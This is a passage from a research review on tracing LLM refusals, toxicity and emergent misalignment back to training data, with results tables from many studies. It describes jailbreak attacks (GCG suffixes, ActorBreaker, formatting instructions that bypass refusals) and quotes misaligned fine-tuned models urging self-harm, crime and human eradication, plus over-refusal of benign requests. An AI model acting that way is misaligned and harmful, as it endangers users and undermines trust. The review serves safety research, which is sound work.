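These are correlations, and the descriptions can mislead. In another dataset, responses that emphasized sustainability won 34 points less often, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. But Movva and colleagues also tested the effect of refusals by retraining. A reward model trained on LMArena chose the safe answer on only 8.9 percent of a safety benchmark, where random guessing would get 25 percent. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained again, safety accuracy rose to 46.2 percent, with no measurable loss on other tasks.

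This is good evidence that a recognizable group of labels shapes how a reward model treats refusals. The result probably overstates what those labels contributed, because reversing them also adds 1,000 labels that favor refusal. Deleting them would be a better test of their original effect.

Some labels may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators who rate greetings or routine facts only because the task requires a rating, and others who are unsure but have no way to say so. Such a label can still have a high attribution score, because the score measures only the label's effect on the model.

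### Counteracting harmful examples

Another approach is to start from a harmful answer, find the training examples that led to it, and use them to correct the model. In *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mixed 1,890 unsafe examples with 39,819 safe ones and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. They then collected 92 prompts for which the unsafe examples had made the model's answers much more harmful.

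The method, LANCET, scores the training examples with a faster method related to EK-FAC that treats a block of several layers as one unit. It then pairs examples that made the harmful answers more likely with examples that made them less likely. Further training on these pairs moves the model away from the first kind and toward the second, while a penalty limits changes to its other predictions. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, assigned by other models.

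| Model | Harmfulness, 92 known prompts | Harmfulness, new prompts | Helpfulness, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the mixture | 0.784 | 0.723 | 0.474 |
| Retrained without the unsafe examples | 0.608 | 0.630 | 0.449 |
| DPO on corrected answers | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.481 |
| LANCET | 0.616 | 0.587 | 0.510 |

DPO on corrected answers fixed the model's responses to the known prompts but hardly changed its responses to new ones. LANCET improved both, which suggests that going back to the training examples fixed more of the problem than correcting individual answers did. LANCET also scored slightly better on new prompts than the retrained model, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

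Retraining without the planted unsafe examples lowered harmfulness by 0.18 on the known prompts and by 0.09 on new ones, so even perfect attribution scores for those examples could not explain more than that. The remaining harmfulness must come from the other fine-tuning data, from earlier training, or from how the judging model assigns its scores.

Han Zhang and colleagues also found that tracing a single harmful answer can make a harmful training example look beneficial. The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt add up to 1, so making one harmful reply more likely can make another less likely. For example, if someone asks for illegal ways to make money, a training example that teaches the model to suggest drug trafficking may lower the probability that it suggests bank robbery. If the target function is the robbery answer, the drug example appears to make the model safer. Scoring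 groups of similar harmful answers together reduced this problem, and harmfulness on new prompts fell from 0.657 with single answers to 0.587 with groups.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) studied toxic text in pretraining and also tested simple deletion. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text, removed the examples with the most influence on toxic output, and retrained it from scratch. Removing up to 10 percent of the data reduced toxicity by at most a tenth. Removing half reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

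They suspected that the scores were picking up common words such as "the", and that one score for a long document hid the few toxic sentences in it. IF-Guide therefore subtracts each example's influence on harmless text, the same kind of contrast that helps with refusals, and scores every token separately. It selects at most 2 percent of the tokens and penalizes the model for predicting them:

loss = −(sum of log p over the other tokens) + (sum of log p over the selected tokens)

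For each test prompt, Coalson and colleagues sampled 25 continuations and checked whether any was toxic. These are the results for Pythia-1B, a larger model that they also trained from scratch:

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| DPO | 43.3% |
| Deleting text flagged by a toxicity classifier | 35.7% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% |

The penalty also made the model less fluent, lowering its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 51 to 46 percent. Applying the same penalty while fine-tuning an existing model reduced toxicity by a similar amount and harmed fluency much less.

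This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that influence scores found the toxic text better than a classifier would, because IF-Guide differs from the deletion method both in using influence scores to select text and in penalizing that text instead of deleting it. A fairer comparison would penalize the text that the classifier flagged. The same classifier also chose the toxic queries and judged the results. Under another classifier, trained to detect subtler toxicity, the share still fell clearly, from 56 to 23 percent.

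Scores from the 160-million-parameter model worked about as well for larger models as those models' own scores did. If this held generally, attribution would take much less compute. It may not, because toxicity is often visible in the words themselves, whereas Grosse and colleagues found that passages sharing a theme with the shutdown reply ranked at the top only in a much larger model.

### Can a refusal be credited to particular examples?

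Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reported in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models learn a fixed refusal much as they learn any other fixed sentence. The researchers fine-tuned a model on harmful prompts mixed with ordinary ones. The response to every harmful prompt was the same refusal in one version, the same unrelated sentence in another, and a safe reply written for that prompt in a third. The model learned to produce the refusal and the unrelated sentence almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, including on harmful prompts it had never seen.

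The prompt-specific replies never matched their targets as closely, partly because the test compares wording and there are many good ways to explain why a request is dangerous. It matters more that the refusal had no clear advantage over a sentence unrelated to safety.

Binchi Zhang and colleagues also compared the gradients of different responses to the same four harmful prompts. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the score that plain gradient similarity would give each response if the target function were the log-probability of the fixed refusal.

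| Training response | Gradient size | Cosine similarity to the fixed refusal's gradient | Gradient similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 58.6 | 1.00 | 3,430 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 54.4 | 0.30 | 960 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 26.2 | 0.23 | 350 |
| Safe reply written for the prompt | 7.3 | −0.05 | −20 |

By this measure, the unrelated sentence appears to teach refusal and the thoughtful reply does not. The exact numbers mean little, because they cover only four prompts and the model's output layer, and the responses differ in length. Still, the result is another reason not to use a stock phrase as the target function.

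The speed of learning also makes it harder to divide credit among copies of the same refusal. TracIn would assign most of the credit to copies seen in the first 100 or so steps, while an influence function computed on the finished model would give every copy a score near zero. Crediting the whole group therefore makes more sense for a fixed refusal. Individual scores may be more meaningful for replies written for particular prompts, because those examples are less interchangeable, but nobody appears to have tested this.

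Further training can also make attribution scores out of date. Binchi Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on safety data and then on 10,000 ordinary instructions. During the second stage, the share of harmful answers rose from 42 to 80 percent when the safety data used fixed refusals, and from 35 to 61 percent when it used replies written for each prompt. A score computed after safety training could therefore describe a refusal that the released model no longer gives.

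### What pretraining supplies

The fixed refusal appeared on new harmful prompts after only about 100 steps, so the model must have had some general way to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones. It probably learned much of this in pretraining. If so, the demonstrations supplied the wording and connected it to a category the model already had. Binchi Zhang and colleagues cite Kissane and others, who found that pretrained models can show refusal-like behavior before any safety training.

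Coalson and colleagues found a similar pattern for toxic text when they examined the word predictions in Pythia-1B's intermediate layers. DPO left these predictions almost unchanged until the last three layers, where the probability of a toxic word ended at 0.13 instead of 0.16. Pretraining with IF-Guide's penalty kept that probability below 0.004 in every layer. Even so, the IF-Guide model produced toxic text for every prompt when they pushed its activations backward along its toxicity direction, so it had learned to suppress toxic words, which requires some representation of them.

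The evidence is weaker for pretraining than for fine-tuning. For large pretrained models, researchers have only attribution scores, which they have not checked by retraining. Coalson and colleagues retrained models from scratch, but only models of up to about a billion parameters, and they studied toxicity rather than refusal. In fine-tuning, researchers have changed labels or examples and measured the effect on models of several billion parameters, although they often planted the bad data themselves.

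None of these studies traces one refusal through both pretraining and fine-tuning, and Grosse and colleagues explain why that is difficult. Many different settings of a model's parameters can fit a small fine-tuning dataset equally well. The optimizer and what the model learned in pretraining determine which one it reaches, and current influence functions don't account for this.

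## Which ordinary-looking examples weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. A chat model trained further on recipes, math problems and product summaries might answer requests it used to decline. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) asked whether a small part of the data causes most of this weakening.

Researchers started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave no fully harmful answers to 520 harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on harmless examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two public instruction datasets, and tested it again. They ranked the examples by how similar their gradients were to a target that contrasted harmful and safe answers.

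| Fine-tuning data | Fully harmful answers, Alpaca | Fully harmful answers, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 highest-scoring examples | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 lowest-scoring examples | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Full dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which led to a rate of 65.8 percent. Ranking by the similarity of internal representations did slightly better on Alpaca, at 71 percent, but it put a set of grade-school math problems in the wrong order. Without the contrast, the lowest-scoring Alpaca examples did more damage than the highest-scoring ones.

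Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or math. Putting ordinary answers into list form also weakened refusals, so an answer's format matters as well as its topic. He and colleagues suspect that such answers make the model less likely to begin a reply with a refusal.

These results come from an older model and very small training sets, and the effect is sometimes smaller. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on OpenAssistant, harmful outputs rose by only about 2 percent, while the model's instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67 percent.

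Content filters are poorly suited to finding these examples because they check whether a text is harmful, and these texts aren't. Reddy and colleagues cite *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) for evidence that standard toxicity filters and safety judges struggle to find them.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how ordinary fine-tuning shifts Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations on harmful requests along two directions, one separating harmful from harmless prompts and the other separating compliance from refusal. The activations moved much further along the second direction than the first, and harmful and harmless prompts remained easy to tell apart. The model apparently still represents a request for a pipe bomb as harmful but is more likely to answer it. If so, a useful score for training examples has to measure how much each one shifts the model toward compliance.

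### Filtering 939,343 examples

He and colleagues scored small datasets, but in *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), Reddy and colleagues applied the idea to all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset from Ai2. They report a 92 percent speedup from their method, SimpleLoRIF, which computes gradients only in the last four transformer blocks, the layers closest to the output. They chose four blocks using a test on math questions, so four may not be the best number for safety.

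They computed the gradients with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. After comparing each example in Tulu 3 with 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, grouped into clusters, they removed the 20 percent that matched most closely and kept the rest as SafeTulu.

To test it, they fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu and on four alternatives. One was the full dataset, and the other three each removed 20 percent of it in a different way. The table shows how often an automated attack called GCG succeeded. GCG adds a string of characters to each harmful request and optimizes the string to make the model comply. Each number is an average over three training runs.

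| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random removal | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Removal by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Removal by He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 22 percent, is the relative drop for Qwen, from 47.7 to 37.0. The 8B model had a larger relative drop, 40 percent, but that is less than 5 points, and random removal alone produced a 2-point drop.

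SafeTulu also had the lowest attack success rates on ActorBreaker, which leads a model toward a harmful answer through several innocent-looking questions, though the improvement over the full dataset was smaller, between 3 and 7 points. Over-refusal and accuracy in math, coding and medicine changed little, so the models didn't become safer just by refusing more requests of every kind. Both safety tests use attacks, so they don't show how often the models refuse a plainly worded request.

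Encouragingly, gradients from one small Qwen model improved Llama and OLMo models too. A separate paper, also called *DataShield* (2026), scores examples with several models at once, and its filtered data likewise made a range of other models safer.

### What did the filter remove?

The filter removed very different shares of the collections that make up Tulu 3.

| Collection | Removed by SimpleLoRIF | Removed by the judge |
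|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| No Robots (general instructions) | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| OpenMath GSM8K (math) | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| CodeAlpaca (code) | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| NuminaMath (math) | 7.9% | 15.4% |

SimpleLoRIF removed about 40 percent of the two safety collections, twice its overall rate. One removed example is a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. SimpleLoRIF scores examples by their similarity to unsafe responses without subtracting their similarity to refusals, so it may be selecting examples partly by subject. Another possibility is that short refusals are poor training data. The removed WildJailbreak examples were 21 percent shorter than the ones it kept, and Binchi Zhang and colleagues found fixed refusals less durable than prompt-specific replies. Retraining on all the data except the removed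 safety examples would show whether they did any harm.

Reddy and colleagues also compared the words in removed and retained examples within each collection:

- In NuminaMath, where the model writes and runs code to solve problems, the filter favored removing examples in which the code had failed with an error.
- In PersonaHub, it removed simple requests to write a Python function 1.74 times as often as the collection's average, and calculus problems about half as often.
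- In a collection of math word problems, it removed arithmetic told as a story more often than problems with explicit algebra.
- In two multilingual collections, it removed English examples more often than examples in other major languages.

They suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general habit of complying immediately, but stress that these patterns are only correlations. The evidence that failed code weakens refusals is especially weak. Even a NuminaMath example with an error message had only about a 13 percent chance of removal, below the 20 percent average for the whole dataset.

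The studies also disagree about which examples are risky. Luxi He and colleagues found lists and math, while Junbo Zhang and colleagues found open-ended questions with long answers, although both used Alpaca and Dolly. The findings overlap on lists, since a request for a list of ideas is open-ended, but not on math. Deleting one type of example therefore probably won't solve the problem. The risk probably depends on the model and the rest of the data, and the scoring methods may also favor different surface features.

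### The insecure-code test

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients can connect harmful behavior to training data on an unrelated subject. They used two models with emergent misalignment, which other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They collected harmful answers from each model to questions unrelated to programming, then scored 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by gradient similarity to those answers.

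The results are AUC values, each the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| Model used for the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After | After, using the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

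The connection is strong for Mistral and weak for Qwen. With Mistral's harmful answers as the target, Qwen usually ranked secure code above insecure code, so the gradients don't seem to reflect a form of misalignment that all models share.

Before the insecure-code training, both models were close to chance. This test therefore supports using gradients to investigate a model that has already gone wrong, but not to screen code before training. The result might also arise because the fine-tuned model predicts both the insecure examples and its own answers well, which could make their gradients similar whatever the answers contain. Repeating the test with the model's harmless answers would help rule this out.

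### Preference pairs that reward compliance

Preference training can weaken refusals too. In April 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire described a case in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had planted. After SFT, the model mostly refused harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused plainly worded ones but often complied when they included a formatting instruction. For example, it refused all 100 times when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95 percent of the time when the request included "no more than 50 words".

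To find the preference pairs responsible, they compared two vectors. Let a(x, r) be the SFT model's average activations over a response r to a prompt x. Then

behavior vector = average over 150 prompts of [a(x, reply after DPO) − a(x, reply before DPO)]

pair vector = a(x, better response) − a(x, worse response)

The behavior vector represents what changed during DPO, and the pair vector represents what one training pair rewards. The attribution score is the cosine similarity between them. A pair in which compliance is labeled as preferred over refusal will tend to have a high score, and swapping its labels flips the sign of the score.

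To test the behavior vector, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with more of the harmful requests that had formatting instructions, while its answers to plain harmful requests hardly changed. The vector therefore captures something more specific than general willingness to comply.

The five highest-scoring pairs involved requests for crude, sexual or mocking content, and in each one the preferred response complied while the other refused. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response was the refusal. One of these was a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show, which seems to teach over-refusal more than safety.

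These labels came from GPT-4o, which graded answers to each prompt from several of 20 language models. The highest-graded answer became the better response. Goodfire considers many of the top pairs mislabeled. A grader that rewards following detailed instructions could easily produce this pattern, because a refusal follows none of them.

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data in three ways, repeated DPO from the SFT model each time, and tested the resulting models on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from real chatbot conversations.

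| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models | 84% |

The 63 percent result is the best evidence that these pairs contributed to the behavior. The swapping result is weaker evidence because swapping also trains the model in the opposite direction, as it did with the LMArena labels. Swapping slightly lowered the model's math score, and both changes slightly increased over-refusal.

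The 84 percent result is harder to interpret. Goodfire ranked the 20 models in four ways, each ranking gave a different set of four models to remove, and 84 percent is the result for the most effective set. That set came from a variant of the method that scores each pair by its best match among the 150 prompts instead of its average match. If the 20 models had contributed equally, removing four would discard more than a third of the pairs, while the first change discarded 8 percent.

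Goodfire compared its method with LESS and with a judge, GPT-5-mini, that rated how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. Goodfire's method reduced the behavior most when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the other two methods did better at 3,000, the smallest number tested. Perhaps they are good at finding the most blatant pairs but less good at ranking the rest.

| Method | Cost of scoring all the pairs |
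|---|---|
| Goodfire's activation vectors | About $30 |
| LESS | About $320 |
| GPT-5-mini judge | $500 |

These costs exclude finding the 150 prompts that define the behavior. To find them, Goodfire generated about 3.2 million responses to 8,000 prompts and had GPT-5-mini rate them all. At the judge's average price per response, the ratings alone would cost about $2,000. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the judge doesn't need them. Activation vectors are therefore much cheaper than gradients here, but cheaper than the judge only if someone already has suitable prompts or can find them in far fewer attempts.

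All these methods require knowing which behavior to look for. Goodfire also tried grouping test prompts and training pairs by the similarity of their vectors, without specifying a behavior first. Two of the groups contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer during DPO. Goodfire doesn't think this technique alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

### When does attribution beat a classifier or a judge?

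In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that moderation classifiers are limited to the categories of harm their developers chose. Their method, DABUF, scores each training example by its similarity to a small set of unsafe examples, so changing the set changes which examples it flags. They also used it to detect gender bias.

DABUF did better than classifiers on one safety dataset, ToxicChat (52.0 versus 44.5), but worse than a classifier called WildGuard on another, XSTest-Response (74.1 versus 85.9). These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 100 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. Models retrained after filtering with DABUF were safer. However, DABUF doesn't fully replace classifiers, because it relies on one, along with a human check, to assemble its unsafe examples.

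*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* presents a revised version of the method, meant to reduce the influence of stop words and harmless facts in the texts it compares. The revised version detected both jailbreaks and gender bias better than the leading classifiers.

In *DATE-LM*, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe also improved safety more than removing the 30 that WildGuard picked. But that comparison covers only the benchmark's "homogeneous" setting.

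A judge can be much better when the problem is visible in the text. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove. The judge's selection included 97 percent of the bad advice, and removing it eliminated the misaligned answers. Filtering with a probe reduced the rate to 2.7 percent, while EK-FAC reduced it only to 12.2 percent, hardly better than the 13.9 percent from random removal.

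Openly harmful text is rare in Tulu 3, so a judge soon runs out of examples to flag. Reddy and colleagues had a judge rate every example from 0 to 5 and broke ties at the cutoff at random. This filtering removed between 15.4 and 15.7 percent of each of seven collections of math, code, tables and science. Such uniform rates suggest that the cutoff fell among examples that scored 0. If so, the judge flagged only about 5 percent of the dataset, and almost three quarters of the removed examples were chosen at random.

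This would also explain what happened when Reddy and colleagues varied the amount of data they removed for Llama 3.2 1B.

| Data removed | Attack success, judge | Attack success, SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Up to 10 percent, gradients and the judge perform too similarly to separate, given the variation between training runs. Gradients do clearly better at 20 percent, the level used in the main comparison, where the judge's choices were probably mostly random. So gradients seem most useful for ranking examples that a judge can't tell apart. A developer could use a judge to remove openly harmful text and then use gradients on the rest, but Reddy and colleagues tested the two methods only separately.

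## Which examples make a model broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning?

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model respond harmfully to harmless requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and its behavior changed far outside programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated eradicating humans. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

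Fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

The flawed content is only part of the cause. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but made clear that it was for educational purposes, the broader misalignment largely disappeared.

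### A harmful character already in the model

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) gives the best-known explanation. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate a malicious character because this lowers the loss on that advice, and the model also adopts the character's other behavior.

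An invented case shows why some training examples might cause broad misalignment more than others. Suppose a model answers as a helpful assistant 99 percent of the time and as a reckless character 1 percent of the time. The reckless character gives a certain piece of terrible advice half the time, and the assistant gives it once in 1,000 replies. When that advice appears, the probability that the reckless character is speaking is 83 percent. If the advice is merely mediocre, so that the assistant gives it once in ten replies instead, the probability is only 5 percent. Gradient descent doesn't perform this calculation, but it may have a similar tendency.

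To test the explanation, Miles Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice. The most important one was active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced such answers. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that strengthening them again can realign the model.

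Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They found that fine-tuned models were most harmful on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training data. Models merely instructed to play an evil persona did not show this pattern. With the same content, training data formatted as advice caused more misalignment than data formatted as code, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5 percent on average.

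The steering experiments are still good evidence that persona features can cause the behavior. But the behavior depends more on the format of the training data than it would if the model had switched completely to an evil character, so the persona account is probably only part of the explanation.

### Scoring 5,900 pieces of bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), Paulo and colleagues asked whether all harmful examples contribute equally to broad misalignment. They fine-tuned the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and did the same with bad advice about cars and education. They asked each model 44 questions unrelated or loosely related to its training topic, ten times each. A judge model scored every reply from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned), and replies scoring below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, the judge considered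 more than 95 percent of replies aligned.

The target function used the same judge scores to weight sampled replies, as described earlier. If two replies to a question score 1 and 9, the average is 5 and their gradients get weights of −4 and +4. An example therefore counts as influential if it makes the misaligned replies more likely relative to the aligned ones.

Paulo and colleagues ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and tested the ranking by retraining. Each condition had 12 runs, combining four random initializations with three orderings of the data. For comparison, they also ranked the examples by how harmful the classifier WildGuard considered them. These are the approximate results for career advice:

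| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

Removing the least influential fifth of the examples made the model more misaligned, even though every example was bad advice. The weaker examples had probably diluted the stronger ones. One of the ten lowest-scoring answers recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, and another recommends basic Excel classes to a business analyst. Both are poor answers that a careless assistant could give. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, one tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to lead a research team at NASA, and another tells someone to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence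 agency.

The differences were larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on small subsets. With 5 percent of the data, or 295 examples, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20 to 60 percent depending on which examples they chose. Even a random 5 percent produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. This explains why removing the most influential fifth helped so little. The remaining examples could teach the model much the same thing, as with the near-identical refusals.

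Paulo and colleagues also divided the data into tenths by influence and trained a model on each. Misalignment fell fairly steadily, from about 20 points above the random baseline for the top tenth to about 20 points below it for the bottom tenth. The ranking did not depend on access to all the test questions, since scores based on only 22 of the 44 worked about as well.

The low-scoring examples also taught the narrow task less well. Training on the least influential fifth reduced bad advice within the training domain from about 95 percent to just under 80 percent. The scores therefore partly measure how strongly an example teaches bad advice at all, rather than how far the bad advice spreads beyond that domain.

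It is still unclear what makes an example influential. A language model rated each example for wrongness, potential for harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the user's vulnerability. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. Miles Wang and colleagues had found slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because their grading set aside absurd or satirical replies, which the obviously wrong data produced more often.

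### Why the better classifier was the worse filter

In a separate experiment, half of the advice was good and half was bad. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest led to slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top fifth.

The AUC measures only whether bad advice ranks above good advice. Out of every 1,000 examples in this mixture, 500 are bad and the filter removes 200, so at least 300 bad ones remain whatever the method. The result therefore depends on which bad examples the filter removes. All 200 of the examples WildGuard removes are bad, compared with about 192 of EK-FAC's. If the examples' effects add up, EK-FAC still removes more total harm as long as the bad examples it removes are on average 4 percent more damaging than WildGuard's.

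This advantage should disappear when a developer can remove all the suspicious data. In Rosser and Lee's experiment with financial advice, the filters removed half of a similar mixture. Filtering with the judge eliminated the misalignment, while filtering with EK-FAC barely helped. The two results are compatible because a classifier is better at separating bad data from good, while attribution is better at ranking examples that are all bad. Kowal and colleagues also found that such examples differ in their effects.

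### Do models agree on the worst examples?

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. All became misaligned, and removing the most influential fifth of the training examples always left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But the most influential examples differed between models. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' influence scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Between different training runs of the same model, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.85.

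Scores from another model still worked as a filter, though generally less well than the model's own. Models from the same family didn't clearly agree more than models from different families. Results also varied by model in the gradient test on insecure code, where one model's harmful answers were a good target for Mistral but a misleading one for Qwen.

One possible reason is that models start with different beliefs. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports. In math, misaligned replies rose from 4 percent after training on mild errors to over 60 percent after training on the most blatant ones. They also taught the model single false facts about current events. The more strongly its activations still favored the true version afterward, the more misaligned it was, with a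 correlation of 0.96 across facts. If this holds for bad advice, the same example could be damaging to a model that already represents the advice as wrong but nearly harmless to one that doesn't. Nobody seems to have compared models' prior beliefs with attribution scores.

Harmless falsehoods are also hard to screen out. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false-fact dataset. Attribution can't find them before training, because it works by tracing the replies of a model that is already misaligned. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict misalignment before training. They combined a language model's reading of the dataset with how often the behavior had emerged in other fine-tuning runs and how often the target model already chose misaligned answers. Their forecasts ranked a harmful combination of model, dataset and behavior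 above a harmless one about 80 percent of the time. Removing flagged examples from UltraChat usually reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

### From examples to words

A piece of bad advice contains many ordinary words, and only some of them may matter. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, scored each token in 6,849 incorrect answers to medical questions. They used a Llama model that other researchers had already made misaligned with such answers:

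token score = log p(token after fine-tuning) − log p(token before fine-tuning)

A token whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.2 scores 2.3. This score is much simpler than an influence function, but it only shows which words the model learned to produce and doesn't identify the words that made it misaligned.

The top 5 percent of tokens had 32 percent of the total positive score. Medical terms were rare among these highest-scoring tokens, but words that express certainty or play down risk, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were more than twice as common there as in the data overall. Rare words tend to score higher anyway, and correcting for this left the pattern intact in Llama but mostly removed it in Qwen.

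Masud and Parvez then trained small new models on the same answers while leaving 40 percent of the response tokens out of the loss. Those tokens stayed in the models' input, but the models were not trained to produce them.

| Tokens left out of the loss | Misaligned replies, Llama 1B | Misaligned replies, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

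The random control rules out the possibility that training on fewer tokens is enough to prevent misalignment. But the highest-scoring tokens tend to be those to which the original model gave the lowest probability, so leaving them out removes much more of the training signal than leaving out random ones, which might itself prevent misalignment. Masud and Parvez acknowledge this and suggest a control that leaves out other tokens with similarly low probabilities. Each condition also had only one training run.

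The confident tone may matter more than the flawed medical content, but the evidence for this is weaker because the two are hard to separate. In a sentence like "it is completely safe to double the dose", the word "safe" adds to the confident tone and also makes the advice wrong. A model that never learns to produce such words may therefore not have learned the bad advice.

### Can anyone blame a source text?

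If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model learned in pretraining, it might be possible to find the texts that taught it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tried to do this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They first found features in four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that caused misalignment when strengthened. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of its replies misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most.

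Many of the top documents described villains, domination or abuse, often on fan pages and blogs. Others had no common topic but shared a sarcastic or mocking tone. To see whether such documents could cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues selected 1,000 for each of three features and made two kinds of training data. For the first, they cleaned up the human-written text and added a suitable question before it. For the second, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B with the same training settings:

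| Training data | Misaligned replies | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents with added questions | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 10.4% | 9.6% |

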